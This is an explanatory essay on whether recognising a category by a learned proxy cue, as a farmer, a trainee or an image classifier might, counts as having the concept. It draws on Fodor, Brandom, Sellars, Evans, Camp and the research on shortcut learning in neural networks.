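# Does recognising a category by a learned proxy cue amount to having the concept?

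## The question, with three ways of telling a cow

Much recognition relies on signs. A birdwatcher can name a warbler from its song without seeing the bird, and a program that labels photographs may output "cow" because the bottom half of the picture is green. Neither the song nor the grass makes the animal what it is, but each accompanies the category often enough for the recogniser to be right most of the time. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked whether such success shows that the recogniser has the concept of the category or only that it can detect the sign. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued the point using dogs and their barking, and a cautionary case in psychology is the horse Clever Hans, who took his answers from his questioners' faces.

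Suppose three recognisers label the same thousand photographs, each showing either a cow or a camel. Where the photographs were taken, cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly on sand. The first recogniser is a farmer who has kept cattle all her life but has left her glasses at home. She sees a dark shape on a green ground and says "cow", because that is what a shape on grass usually turns out to be. The second is a trainee who has never heard of cows. He has been taught only to say "cow" whenever there is grass in a picture and "camel" otherwise. The third is an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to label new ones, and it also responds to the grass. All three produce the same labels, including the same mistakes. Which of them has the concept COW?

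Most people will probably say that the farmer has the concept of a cow and the trainee does not, and will hesitate over the classifier. All three give the same labels, so the labels cannot be the reason people judge them differently.

### Categories, concepts and having one

A *category* is a class of things in the world, such as cows or pneumonia cases. A *concept* is the mental or internal representation a thinker uses to think about a category as that category. Writers often put concepts in capitals, so COW is the concept of cows. In *Concepts and Categories*, a survey of the psychological research, Rips, Smith and Medin (2012) describe the category as what the concept refers to.

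*Sorting* means separating members of a category from non-members, whatever the basis. A vending machine sorts coins, though no one thinks it has ideas about money. People can also sort without concepts. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives speech sounds as an example. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as belonging to different categories, but they don't need a representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought to hear the difference. The entry defines a concept as something that refers to things in the world and can combine with other concepts in conscious thinking. Someone who has the concept COW can wonder whether a cow is ill, or whether there are cows in Greenland.

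That definition would exclude most classifiers because it requires conscious thought. Researchers who work with animals often require less, and want to know only whether an animal's responses generalise across a category. *Concept possession*, meaning whatever a thinker must have or be able to do to count as having a concept, is therefore part of the dispute. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), philosophers of mind have taken concepts to be, among other things, rules of inference and abilities to discriminate. The trainee has an ability to discriminate, but he uses it to tell grass from sand. This lets him separate most cows from most camels only because of where the animals live.

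### Being a cow and looking like one

A *constitutive feature* makes a thing a member of its category, while a *proxy cue* only correlates with membership. The two differ in more than reliability, as an example from Smith and Medin (1981), in *The Classical View*, shows. Suppose no bachelor ever wore a wedding band. Every bachelor would then have a bare finger, just as every bachelor is unmarried, but only being unmarried would be essential, because a bachelor who put on a ring would still be a bachelor.

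The distinction was important in a dispute about definitions. On the classical view, a concept has a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Psychologists found, however, that people sort robins into the bird category faster than eagles, and eagles faster than ostriches. Every bird meets a definition of "bird" equally well, so people seemed to be using typical features such as flight and small size, and many psychologists concluded that the classical view was false. Rey (1983) replied to this argument in *Concepts and stereotypes*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* Illustrates his reply with birds, saying that what it takes to look like a bird differs from what it takes to be one. People may therefore sort by typical features even if the concept's definition uses quite different conditions.

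The reply blocks a direct inference from how people sort things to which concept they have, which is the inference at issue with the three recognisers. We cannot conclude from the farmer's use of grass that she takes cows to be things on grass, or from the trainee's correct answers that he is thinking about cows. The reply does not supply the missing definitions, which philosophers have found for very few interesting concepts in more than two thousand years.

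Psychologists drew a similar distinction between two parts of a concept. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, describe "dual theories" from the early 1980s, on which a concept has an *identification procedure* for quick judgements and a *core* that people consult when they have time. In a 1984 example, clothing, hair and voice belong to the identification procedure for gender, and sexual organs to the core. A 1983 study by Sharon Armstrong and her colleagues gave some experimental support. Their subjects rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34 and classified it faster, though they all agreed that a number is either even or it isn't. Laurence and Margolis suggest that such ratings reflect the usual signs of a category, which people need not mistake for what makes something a member.

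A core is still something a person believes, and beliefs can be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* distinguishes between what makes something a star, what a person thinks makes it one, and what that person uses to identify stars. People who once blamed smallpox on evil spirits or bad blood were wrong about smallpox, so they must have been thinking about smallpox. Laurence and Margolis therefore argue, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that a person can have a concept while being badly wrong about the nature of the thing.

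The farmer can have COW without knowing the constitutive feature of cows, which is presumably something in their biology, so knowing that feature cannot be the test for having the concept. But she treats the grass as evidence of something else, and when she finds her glasses and sees a hump, she takes back the word "cow". *Retraction* is withdrawing a classification on learning that the cue was present without the category. The trainee has nothing to retract, because he said "cow" when there was grass, which was right by the only standard anyone has given him.

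### Two uses of the word "concept"

Some of the disagreement over such cases arises because people use the word "concept" differently. Edouard Machery, a philosopher of psychology, says that cognitive scientists use "a concept of x" to mean a body of information about x, stored in long-term memory, that people draw on by default in most of their higher thinking. Philosophers more often mean the component of a thought that refers to x. Rey (2009), in a review of Machery's *Doing Without Concepts*, mentions a proposal to call the body of information a "conception" and to keep "concept" for what stays stable while conceptions vary. Many people's prototype of a doctor may be a man in a white coat, but Rey thinks someone who really could not conceive of a young woman doctor in a dark coat would have failed to grasp the concept.

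The choice of word changes the verdict on ordinary cases. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, considers a person who identifies snakes correctly but believes they are slimy. On one view, this person has the wrong concept of a snake. Externalists, who hold that reference depends on relations between the thinker and the outside world, would say the concept is fine and the belief is false.

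In the case of the photographs, if a concept is a body of information, one could say that the trainee has a very poor concept of a cow, with one item in it. If a concept is instead what refers to cows, it doesn't matter how little information he has. The problem is that nothing ties his word to cows rather than to grassy scenes. Machery's definition doesn't fully avoid this problem either, since the information has to be *about* x. Rey makes a version of this point when he argues that if two people have different prototypes of a dog, something must make both of them prototypes of dogs.

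O'Shaughnessy and Sprevak (2024), in *Concepts are Containers*, try to reconcile the two uses. They treat a concept as a container of stored knowledge about a single category. Psychologists tend to use the word for the contents and philosophers for the label. The information that cows have udders is not itself a COW concept, though it may be inside one. The farmer's rule about grass would be another item in the container. Whether the classifier has a container at all, or just the rule, is much harder to say, and an engineer who reports that a network "has learned the concept of a cow" could mean either. A high score is decent evidence that the network holds information useful for sorting cows, but weaker evidence that anything in the network refers to them.

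### How a classifier comes by its rule

To build a classifier, engineers collect labelled photographs and split them at random into a training set and a test set. During training, an algorithm runs the training photographs through a neural network and gradually adjusts the network's numerical weights so that its outputs match the labels more closely. The network receives no account of what makes a cow a cow, so it can learn any regularity that connects the pictures to the labels. The engineers then fix the weights and count the correct answers on the test set. Because the split was random, both sets follow the same distribution, and the test is called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed). If the cows in the training set stand on grass, so do those in the test set. A test on systematically different pictures is called "out of distribution", or o.o.d.

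In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use this contrast to define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. tests but fails on o.o.d. tests, where the intended rule would still work. They illustrated it by training a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could separate them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No i.i.d. test can distinguish these rules. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by position. They admit that which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging.

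Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give a more formal definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. A task maps input features to a target, and some subset *R* of those features is relevant to solving the task as intended. Let *c*(*f*, *t*), a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly feature *f* correlates with target *t*. The correlation is spurious if *f* lies outside *R*, even if *c* equals 1, as with the bachelors' bare fingers. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Some spurious correlations are world-induced. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from sampling, as when the only photographer who signs the pictures happens to photograph waterbirds.

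Geirhos and colleagues identify a shortcut by how a rule performs when conditions change, whereas Steinmann and colleagues identify it by *reliance*, the causal use of information in producing the output. Information can be *decodable*, meaning that a second, simple classifier can read it from the network's internal activity, without the network using it.

A feature can also be relevant without being constitutive. *R* depends on the task, as Steinmann and colleagues stress. For somebody who wants to sort pictures by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is the distraction. Even in the ordinary task, where everybody wants the network to use the animal's outline, the outline does not make anything a cow, since a good plastic cow has it too. Strictly, then, shape is also a proxy cue, though a much better one than grass, and a classifier with no shortcuts at all might still recognise cows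 only by their looks.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose the test set contains 500 cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. The rule is "grass means cow, sand means camel".

| Photographs | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 |

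The rule scores 95%. It gets all 50 photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass wrong. These are *cue-conflict cases*, items in which the proxy cue indicates the wrong category. On a new set where background and animal are unrelated, with 250 photographs of each combination, the rule gets 500 of 1,000 right, no better than chance. With the original proportions reversed, so that 475 of the cows stand on sand and 475 of the camels on grass, it gets 50 right.

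The overall score does not show any of this. A recogniser can score 950 with anywhere from 0 to 50 of the 50 cue-conflict cases right, as long as the rest of its correct answers come from the other 950 cases. A classifier that went by the animals' shape and made its mistakes evenly across the set would get the same score with 47 or 48 of the conflict cases correct.

Counting the conflict cases separately therefore distinguishes a classifier that uses grass from one that uses shape, but not the farmer from the trainee. Without her glasses, the farmer also scores 0 out of 50, though she has had the concept all along. The difference shows only afterwards, when someone tells her that one of the grassy pictures shows a camel and she changes her answer. It is not obvious what the corresponding step would be for the classifier. An engineer can add the picture to the training set with the right label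 and retrain the network, but that may only give it a different rule, and it is debatable whether that counts as retracting an answer.

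## Arguments that sorting by a cue is not enough

The trainee who says "cow" whenever he sees grass gets 50 photographs wrong, because in those the animal doesn't match the background. Suppose instead that every cow in the world stood on grass and nothing else did. The trainee would never make a mistake, but he still wouldn't know what a cow was. Jerry Fodor used a similar case, with dogs and barking, against a view of concepts that he thought almost everyone in his field held.

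### Having a concept as being able to sort and infer

On that view, having a concept means having certain abilities. Fodor (2004), in *Having Concepts*, calls this "concept pragmatism" and finds it in behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner and in Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson. He thinks psychologists assume it too. They routinely test whether a creature has a concept by testing whether it can tell things that fall under it from things that don't.

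Fodor reduces the view to two abilities, inferring and sorting. A person who has the concept TREE and believes that an old woman swallowed a tree should be ready to infer that she swallowed something vegetable. Sorting applies only to concepts that have something to do with observation. If RED is one of these, a person who has RED can separate red things from the rest, and a colour-blind person may not have RED at all. Having AND involves only inferring, because nobody expects to sort objects by it.

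Christopher Peacocke gives the most careful version of this argument in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He gives each concept a *possession condition*, a statement of what a thinker must be able to do to have it, and holds that a correct account of grasping a concept determines everything there is to that concept. To have the concept of conjunction, for instance, a thinker must find it compelling, without further argument, to move from "p and q" to p, from "p and q" to q, and from p and q taken separately to "p and q". The thinker must also find these moves compelling because of their form. Fodor explains in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of the book, that part of grasping some other concepts is seeing immediately that they apply to something one perceives.

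Fodor holds that to have the concept DOG is to be able to think about dogs "as such". This excludes a person who thinks about dogs only under some other description. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, for example, someone can think about Granny's favourite animals without having DOG. Fodor's account is much less useful to experimenters than the sorting view, which is appealing because it lets them test for a concept with pictures.

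### Dogs and barkers

Someone could have the concept BARKER, meaning a thing that barks, without having the concept DOG. If all dogs barked and nothing else did, this person could be asked to put the dogs in one pen and the other animals in another, and get every one right by listening to each animal, but he would be separating barkers from non-barkers.

Fodor's opponents would agree that "dog" and "barker" are different concepts. Peacocke counts two concepts as distinct when replacing one with the other can turn a thought that is uninformative to a thinker into an informative one. Someone who knows that dogs are animals might be surprised to learn that barkers are animals, even if all dogs, and only dogs, barked.

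So we can't tell from a perfect score which concept the person used. We can still ask what he would do with a silent dog, or with something that barks and isn't a dog, even though the imagined world contains neither. Fodor agrees that the answer matters.

| Animal | Sorting by DOG | Sorting by BARKER |
|---|---|---|
| Barking dog | In | In |
| Silent cat | Out | Out |
| Silent dog | In | Out |
| Barking seal | Out | In |

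The last two rows are cue-conflict cases, and an experimenter can supply them with real animals, since seals bark and basenjis, a breed of dog, seldom do. Fodor adds that how the person would sort them depends on what he "has in mind", and that this involves a representation of the criterion playing the right kind of causal role. In other words, it depends on reliance, meaning which information actually produces the answer.

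The table is slightly oversimplified, because someone who has the concept DOG can also give the BARKER answer. A woman who has kept dogs for years hears a seal barking behind a wall and says "dog". Like the farmer, she will take the word back once she has seen the animal properly. The man who has only BARKER will see nothing to correct however long he looks, because the seal does bark.

### Agreement in every possible case

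Questions about silent dogs can separate DOG from BARKER because silent dogs are at least possible. Some pairs of concepts can't be separated this way. A triangle is a closed figure with three angles, and a trilateral is a closed figure with three straight sides. Every possible triangle is a trilateral and vice versa, so a person going by angles and a person going by sides would sort every figure, real or imaginary, the same way. Yet a person might have the concept TRIANGLE without having TRILATERAL, perhaps because she has never thought about sides. Fodor gives TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME as another pair, since a child who can pick out pairs of socks may never have heard of prime numbers.

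If agreement in every possible case isn't enough to show that someone has the concept C, the only alternative Fodor can find is sorting *according to C*. But nobody can sort according to a concept she doesn't have, so on this account a person has C if she can sort things in a way that requires her to have C. Fodor objects that this is circular.

The argument is a good one against a definition, because a definition of what it is to have a concept, whether Peacocke's or anyone else's, cannot rely on that concept. One way to avoid this problem would be to describe the sorter's inner state by its causes and effects, as an engineer can describe an adding circuit without supposing that the circuit understands addition. It is not obvious whether such a description could distinguish TRIANGLE from TRILATERAL, and Fodor's own theory of what makes DOG refer to dogs faces the same problem with this pair.

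The argument is weaker as a claim about evidence. Quilty-Dunn (2020), who sides with Fodor, says in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition* that abilities can be excellent evidence that a creature has a concept, even though having the concept does not consist in having those abilities.

The triangle example is also less relevant to proxy cues than it may seem. A proxy cue only correlates with the category, so there is always a possible case in which one is present without the other. If someone can produce such a case, sorting will distinguish a person who goes by the cue from one who goes by the category. However, such tests rule out candidate cues only one at a time. A person who correctly sorts silent dogs and barking seals is not going by the bark, but he may be going by the smell.

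### Pain and its symptoms

Fodor's next example is other people's pain. We cannot feel it, so we all have to recognise it by cues such as wincing, holding the sore place or crying out. On Fodor's reading, Wittgenstein thought that having a concept typically requires knowing a criterion for applying it, and that the criterion is part of what the concept means. On this view, the criterion for other people's pain is behaviour, so someone who has the concept PAIN must be able to tell people in pain from others by their winces and cries.

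But PAIN is not the concept of wincing and crying out. A person could learn to pick out that behaviour accurately and have only a concept of the behaviour, just as the man with the pens had only the concept BARKER. So the sorting does not show that the person has PAIN. Fodor thinks Wittgenstein never managed to say whether pain was a kind of behaviour or something else.

In a footnote, Fodor allows that a person who sorts by behaviour that she *takes to be a symptom of pain* shows that she has PAIN. He mentions this exception only to point out that it is no use as a definition, since one cannot take something to be a symptom of pain without already having the concept. That is true, but the exception also covers the farmer, who has to have COW to treat the green ground as a sign of cows. Similarly, a doctor who recognises measles by the rash is not confused about measles. Using a proxy cue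 is therefore no evidence against having the concept.

Weiskopf's *Observational concepts* discusses a clear case of a proxy cue, which comes from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Uncles have no common look, so one cannot pick them out by sight in a crowded room. If all the uncles, and nobody else, agree to raise their hands, someone who knows about the agreement can pick them out at a glance. Prinz concludes that a person who has arranged this perceives that the men are uncles. Weiskopf disagrees, because the person links raised hands to uncles through knowledge of the arrangement, not through eyesight. On either view, the person has the concept UNCLE. A latecomer told only to count the raised hands would reach the same number, but we could not tell from his count whether he knows what an uncle is.

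### Concepts combine and recognition does not

Fodor has another argument against tying concepts to recognition, which he thought decisive. People can think an enormous number of new thoughts, and anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The usual explanation is *compositionality*: thoughts are built from concepts, and the content of a thought depends on the contents of its concepts and how they are combined. A person who has BROWN and COW gets BROWN COW without further training. Fodor and Lepore call compositionality the "sovereign test" for theories of what words mean, and say that hardly any current theory passes it.

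Fodor begins by arguing that a person can have the concept DOG without being able to recognise every dog. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and there might be a dog so like a cat that no human being could tell it was a dog. If having DOG required sorting these correctly, no human being would have it. The most that anyone can reasonably require is that a person recognise *good instances* under *favourable conditions*, such as an ordinary dog in daylight.

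Good instances and favourable conditions for recognising them do not combine in the way concepts do. Fodor imagines a night-flying bluebird that sings a particular song after dark. Blue things are easiest to spot in broad daylight and night-fliers at night, but the best way to find a night-flying bluebird is to listen for its song. No one could work that out from knowing how to recognise blue things, birds and things that fly at night. Pet fish are a real example. A goldfish in a bowl is a good instance of a pet fish, but a good instance of a pet would be more like a dog, and a good instance of a fish would be more like a trout.

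A person might recognise pets and fish well but not pet fish. If recognising good instances were part of having a concept, Fodor argues, this person could have PET and FISH but lack PET FISH, and the usual explanation of how people think new thoughts would fail. He concludes that recognition is not part of having any concept, not even RED.

Several philosophers have replied that Fodor asks for too much. Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, accepts that being able to recognise what the parts of a complex concept refer to does not guarantee being able to recognise what the whole refers to, but he denies that this rules out recognitional concepts. He believes that WATER is a *recognitional concept*, one that a person has only if she can recognise water in normal conditions. Someone who has the concept WATER TANK must also have WATER, which is part of it, and so must be able to recognise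 water. In this sense the complex concept inherits the requirement on its part. She need not be able to recognise water tanks, and many people who can think about water tanks could probably walk past one without noticing. To explain how people think new thoughts, we need to assume that complex concepts contain simpler ones and that what the whole refers to depends on what the parts refer to. Neither assumption requires an ability to recognise what the whole refers to.

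Peacocke gave much the same answer in his own reply to Fodor. He argued that concepts combine at the level of what they refer to, so concepts that have requirements of recognition or inference attached can be combined without difficulty.

Weiskopf also accepts the reply and adds a reason to expect the pattern Fodor noticed. Suppose perception contains one device that responds to the typical look of fish and another that responds to the typical look of food. These two would not produce a third device that responds to the confetti-like flakes people feed to fish. Recognising fish food requires knowing what fish eat. Without the third device, a person can still combine the concepts FISH and FOOD to think about fish food.

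Recanati reports Fodor's reply that his critics only stipulate that complex concepts inherit the requirements on their parts, whereas his own principle explains it. Recanati thinks nothing is left to explain once we grant that WATER TANK contains WATER, and this seems right. Dahlgrün (2010), in *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions*, thinks Fodor's attacks rest on fallacies in all central respects. But he also thinks that the notion of a recognitional concept isn't a sensible candidate for a theory of concepts and that philosophers should drop it.

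Cases of brain damage are better evidence against recognitional concepts. In associative agnosia, a person can see an object and often describe its features but cannot say what it is. Weiskopf cites a patient, C.K., who could not recognise some objects by sight but could recognise them by touch and answer questions about what they looked like. Another patient, ELM, who played in a military brass band, had trouble identifying brass instruments by sight but could describe their other properties in detail. Both men seem to have kept their concepts of these objects even though their visual recognition was impaired.

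The combination argument and the argument from dogs and barkers have different targets. The combination argument is about whether recognition is *necessary* for having a concept. Even if Recanati is right that it sometimes is, it doesn't follow that a recogniser that can do nothing else has the concept. The example of the man with the pens raises the question of whether recognition is *sufficient*, which none of these replies addresses.

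### What the parrot lacks

Wilfrid Sellars, and later Robert Brandom, thought that having a concept requires reasoning as well as sorting. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot could be as accurate as a person who says the same words on the same occasions, or more accurate. Brandom also points out that iron reliably rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones, so in a way it sorts its surroundings into wet and dry, but nobody credits it with a concept of water.

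On Brandom's account, the person understands how "That's red" relates to other claims, and the parrot does not. If a thing is scarlet then it is red, and if it is red then it is coloured and not green. Someone who says "That's red" commits herself to all this, and other people can ask for her reasons or point out that she has contradicted herself. The parrot makes no such commitment when it says "red". For Brandom, a response counts as applying a concept only if it has a place in this network of reasons.

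In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars describes a necktie seller called John who has only ever seen colours in daylight. When his shop gets electric lighting, he says that a tie is green, but a friend takes him outside, where it is blue. John is baffled at first, but he learns to say only that a tie *looks* green until he knows about the light. Sellars concludes that having the concept GREEN takes more than responding correctly to green things. A person also has to know something about the conditions in which one can tell a colour by looking. John has learned to withdraw an answer when the conditions are wrong, as the farmer does when she finds her glasses.

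Fodor thinks there is no good way to say how much reasoning a concept requires. If having DOG means accepting every inference about dogs that one in fact accepts, then no two people share the concept, since everyone has some odd belief about dogs. If it means accepting only the essential inferences, somebody has to say which ones they are. Fodor argues that even "dogs are animals" could fail to qualify. Adapting Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about cats, he imagines discovering that dogs were robots from Mars all along. A person could then reject the inference and still understand DOG as well as anyone. Fodor says that picking out the essential inferences would require separating what is true in virtue of meaning from what merely happens to be true of dogs, and he follows W. V. Quine in thinking that nobody has ever managed this. Peacocke replied that his theory relies only on the idea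 of the *a priori*, of things that a thinker can be entitled to believe without evidence from experience, and doesn't need anything to be true in virtue of meaning alone.

Fodor also thinks that it is still circular to explain having a concept by the inferences a person accepts. A person might accept "John swims" after hearing "John swims and Mary swims" out of reflex or because of a rare disease, and this would not show that she had the concept of conjunction. She has to accept it because she understands the premise, which requires already having the concept.

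The point about reflexes also applies to Brandom's account. Suppose the trainee's employer teaches him to write "animal" and "gives milk" on the form whenever he has said "cow". He now produces the right conclusions but still knows only about grass. An engineer could do the same for a classifier with a table that prints "mammal" after every "cow". Brandom would say that these are more trained responses, with no reasoning in them, and surely he would be right. But then producing the right conclusions is no better than sorting correctly as a definition of having the concept. It is better evidence, because someone without the concept has to learn or be given each conclusion separately. A useful test would be whether the trainee stops writing "gives milk" when he learns that the animal in the picture is a bull.

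Brandom's requirement also rules out any creature without language from having concepts. Many people who study animals or infants find this unacceptable, and some philosophers have looked for a requirement that a thinker could meet without talking.

### Putting the same concept to other uses

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed a requirement on thought that he called the *Generality Constraint*. If a person can think that *a* is *F*, she must also have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has an idea of, and that *b* is *F*, for every individual *b* she has an idea of. A farmer who can think about three of her cows, Daisy, Bella and Nell, and can think of a cow as lame, hungry, brown or pregnant, therefore has twelve thoughts available to her. If she could think that Daisy was lame and that Bella was hungry but could not think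 that Bella was lame, Evans would say that she had a single, unstructured response to Daisy's limp rather than a separate concept LAME.

Evans allowed an exception for predicates of the wrong category, so presumably nobody need be able to think that the number seven is lame. Elisabeth Camp has argued against this exception, but in other ways she requires less than Evans or Brandom. On her 2009 account, concepts are representational abilities that a thinker must be able to recombine systematically, on her own initiative and without a present stimulus. Camp describes creatures that only respond to what is in front of them as "passive reactors, at the mercy of their environments". A creature doesn't need language to do better than this, but it does need to be able to think about food, for example, when there is none around.

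The demand for independence from the stimulus fits a complaint by others that research on concepts has focused too narrowly on categorisation. Shea (2022) finds it understandable that most of this work has been about categorisation, since experimenters need to give their subjects something to respond to, but he thinks the ability to work out what to do, unprompted by anything in view, matters just as much. Margolis makes the same complaint in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, particularly about the focus on how people apply concepts in perception.

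Quilty-Dunn objects that Camp has confused having a concept with being able to use it. He imagines a thinker with very poor working memory who has the concept HORSE THAT IS SMALLER THAN THE LARGEST CLYDESDALE ON EARTH. Whenever she tries to build a longer thought with it, her memory fails before she finishes. She has the concept but can't recombine it. A whole species might be like this by nature, able to apply a concept to what it sees but unable to keep the concept in mind once the thing has gone. If a surgeon implanted a chip that improved such an animal's memory, the animal might start thinking with the concept at once, and it would be odd to say that the chip had supplied the concept.

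Quilty-Dunn takes concepts to be symbols, a version of the view that they are mental representations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the default in cognitive science. He concludes that having a concept is having the right symbol stored in memory, even if one cannot retrieve it. For example, a person who slaps her forehead when she hears the answer to a quiz question already had the answer stored. This goes beyond Fodor, who thought that having the concept DOG meant being able to think about dogs. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, says that Fodor was more of a pragmatist than he realised. McGinn argues that somebody with a splitting headache may be unable to think about prime numbers and still have the concept, just as a paralysed man has legs though he cannot walk.

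Camp could accept much of this. She already grants that an injury or a strange chemical reaction might stop a thinker from recombining a concept she has. Quilty-Dunn asks why it should matter whether the obstacle is an injury or the animal's normal design, and it is hard to think of a reason. But on his view, having a concept requires no ability at all, so no failure on a test can show that a thinker lacks one. The evidence has to come from how the thinker represents things, so Quilty-Dunn spends most of his paper on the format of representations in human and animal vision.

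### What each account implies for the farmer, the trainee and the classifier

Here are the verdicts on the recognisers, for a classifier that takes in a picture and puts out a label.

| What having COW requires | Farmer | Trainee | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting good instances in good conditions | Has it, given her glasses | Lacks it: he fails with a cow on sand | Lacks it, for the same reason |
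| Being able to think about cows as such (Fodor) | Has it | Lacks it | The labels do not settle it |
| A place in inference (Sellars, Brandom) | Has it | Lacks it: his "cow" has the inferences of "grass" | Lacks it |
| Free recombination (Evans) | Has it | Lacks it, but has GRASS | Lacks it |
| Recombination without a stimulus (Camp) | Has it | Lacks it, but has GRASS | Lacks it |
| The right stored symbol (Quilty-Dunn) | Has it | Lacks it | Depends on what the network stores |

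The classifier fails Evans's test because it can apply only one label, and only to the picture it is given. Adding more labels would not be enough to pass. A classifier with separate outputs for "brown" and "cow" will give both for a photograph of a brown cow, but also for one of a white cow standing next to a brown dog, so the labels don't identify which animal is brown. The classifier fails Camp's test simply because it does nothing until somebody gives it a picture.

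The trainee is a problem for these accounts because he can pass any test of flexibility that Evans or Camp could set, even though his thoughts are about grass. He is an ordinary adult who reasons with the word "cow" and recombines it with other words as well as anyone. He can infer that where there are cows there has probably been rain, and he can wonder, with no photograph in sight, whether there are any cows in Greenland. Evans's and Camp's requirements are good for telling whether a recogniser has a concept at all, but not for telling which concept it has. If a program learned to recombine its labels freely, we would still have to ask whether its concept was of dogs or of barkers.

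## Arguments that a cue can be enough

Some philosophers, including Fodor, think the trainee's word "cow" lacks only the right causal connection to cows. On this kind of view, a person has the concept DOG because dogs reliably trigger a certain mental symbol in her. Her beliefs about dogs and the cues she uses to recognise them don't matter in themselves. If dogs trigger the symbol through their barking, that is enough for her to have the concept.

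Fodor isn't contradicting his argument about the man with the pens here, though the two claims sound like opposites because dogs reliably set off a symbol in that man too, by barking. The explanation lies in how causal theories deal with mistakes.

### Smoke, tree rings and mistakes

Causal theories treat thoughts as effects that carry information about their reliable causes, just as twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years and smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire. Margolis (1998) gives an example in *How to Acquire a Concept*. On the simplest version of the theory, the concept BREAD is about bread because bread reliably causes people to think BREAD.

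But mistakes can be reliable too. At night and from a certain angle, a crumpled bag looks like a cat, and a person who sees it will think CAT whenever those conditions recur. So CAT has two reliable causes, cats and crumpled bags. The *disjunction problem* is to explain why it nevertheless refers to cats and not to cats-or-bags. If it referred to cats-or-bags, the person who saw the bag would have been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other unwanted causes, including a dose of LSD and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs when no dog is present.

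Smoke and tree rings don't have this problem because they can't be wrong. A doorbell can be wrong, in a way, if a fault makes it ring when nobody has pushed the button. But as Feser (2010) explains in a discussion of the philosopher Fred Dretske, this counts as a mistake only because people use doorbells to find out about callers. A theory of thought can't rely on that kind of use, because somebody else would then have to give our thoughts their uses.

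One response is to count only what happens in normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance, when nobody confuses a fox with a dog. But then the symbol might mean "dog in good light". And even in good light, a dog affects the brain only through an image on the retina, which could equally be counted as the cause.

Another response appeals to function. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze, and these rabbits outlive the others. One could argue that the neurons therefore have the function of detecting dogs. But a rabbit that froze at anything that looked like a dog would have done just as well, so it isn't clear that natural selection determines whether the neurons' function is to detect dogs or things that look like dogs.

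In 1981 Dretske proposed that learning fixes a concept's content. A teacher trains a pupil to apply a symbol to dogs and to nothing else, and if the pupil later applies it to a fox, he is wrong. Fodor asked what would have happened if a fox had turned up just before the training ended. If the pupil would have applied the symbol to it too, we could equally say that he had learned DOG OR FOX. The natural reply, that the teacher meant him to learn about dogs, explains the pupil's concept by the teacher's, when the aim was to explain how anyone comes to have a concept in the first place. An engineer who trains a classifier on labelled photographs is in much the same position as this teacher.

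### Which connection depends on which

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, starts from the observation that crumpled bags make people think CAT only because cats do. If cats stopped having this effect, bags that looked like cats would stop having it too. The reverse isn't true, since people could learn never to be fooled by bags and would go on recognising cats. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. In full, a symbol "X" means X if:

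1. it is a law that Xs cause "X"s;
2. anything else that causes "X"s does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
3. the dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the first connection would break the others at once.

The third condition excludes the history of how a response was acquired. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but nobody wants to conclude that salivating is a thought about food. The Encyclopedia also describes a person who learns to apply a symbol to dogs only by observing foxes. It would be odd if her symbol meant FOX for that reason.

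This gives sensible answers about barking. The man with the pens has a symbol that dogs set off only because they bark. If all dogs fell silent, he would stop responding to them but would still respond to a barking seal. If he stopped responding to barks, dogs would have no effect on him. So his symbol means BARKER. For the woman who has kept dogs for years, the response to barks depends on the response to dogs. A bark makes her think DOG because she knows that dogs bark. If she heard that all dogs had lost their voices, she would stop responding to barks but would still recognise dogs by sight. The two use the same cue, but we can tell them apart without asking what either has in mind.

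As a general theory it is harder to defend. A microelectrode in the right part of the brain could presumably set off the symbol even if dogs didn't, which violates the second condition, and the same goes for almost any symbol. The theory also has trouble with things people can't distinguish. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once took for one, and at that time neither could have stopped setting off the symbol without the other stopping too. The dependence is then symmetric, and the theory doesn't assign the symbol a meaning. The theory also has to explain why foxes set off a dog symbol only because dogs do. The obvious explanation is that the symbol means dog and people mistake foxes for dogs, but this is circular if the dependence is supposed to explain what the symbol means.

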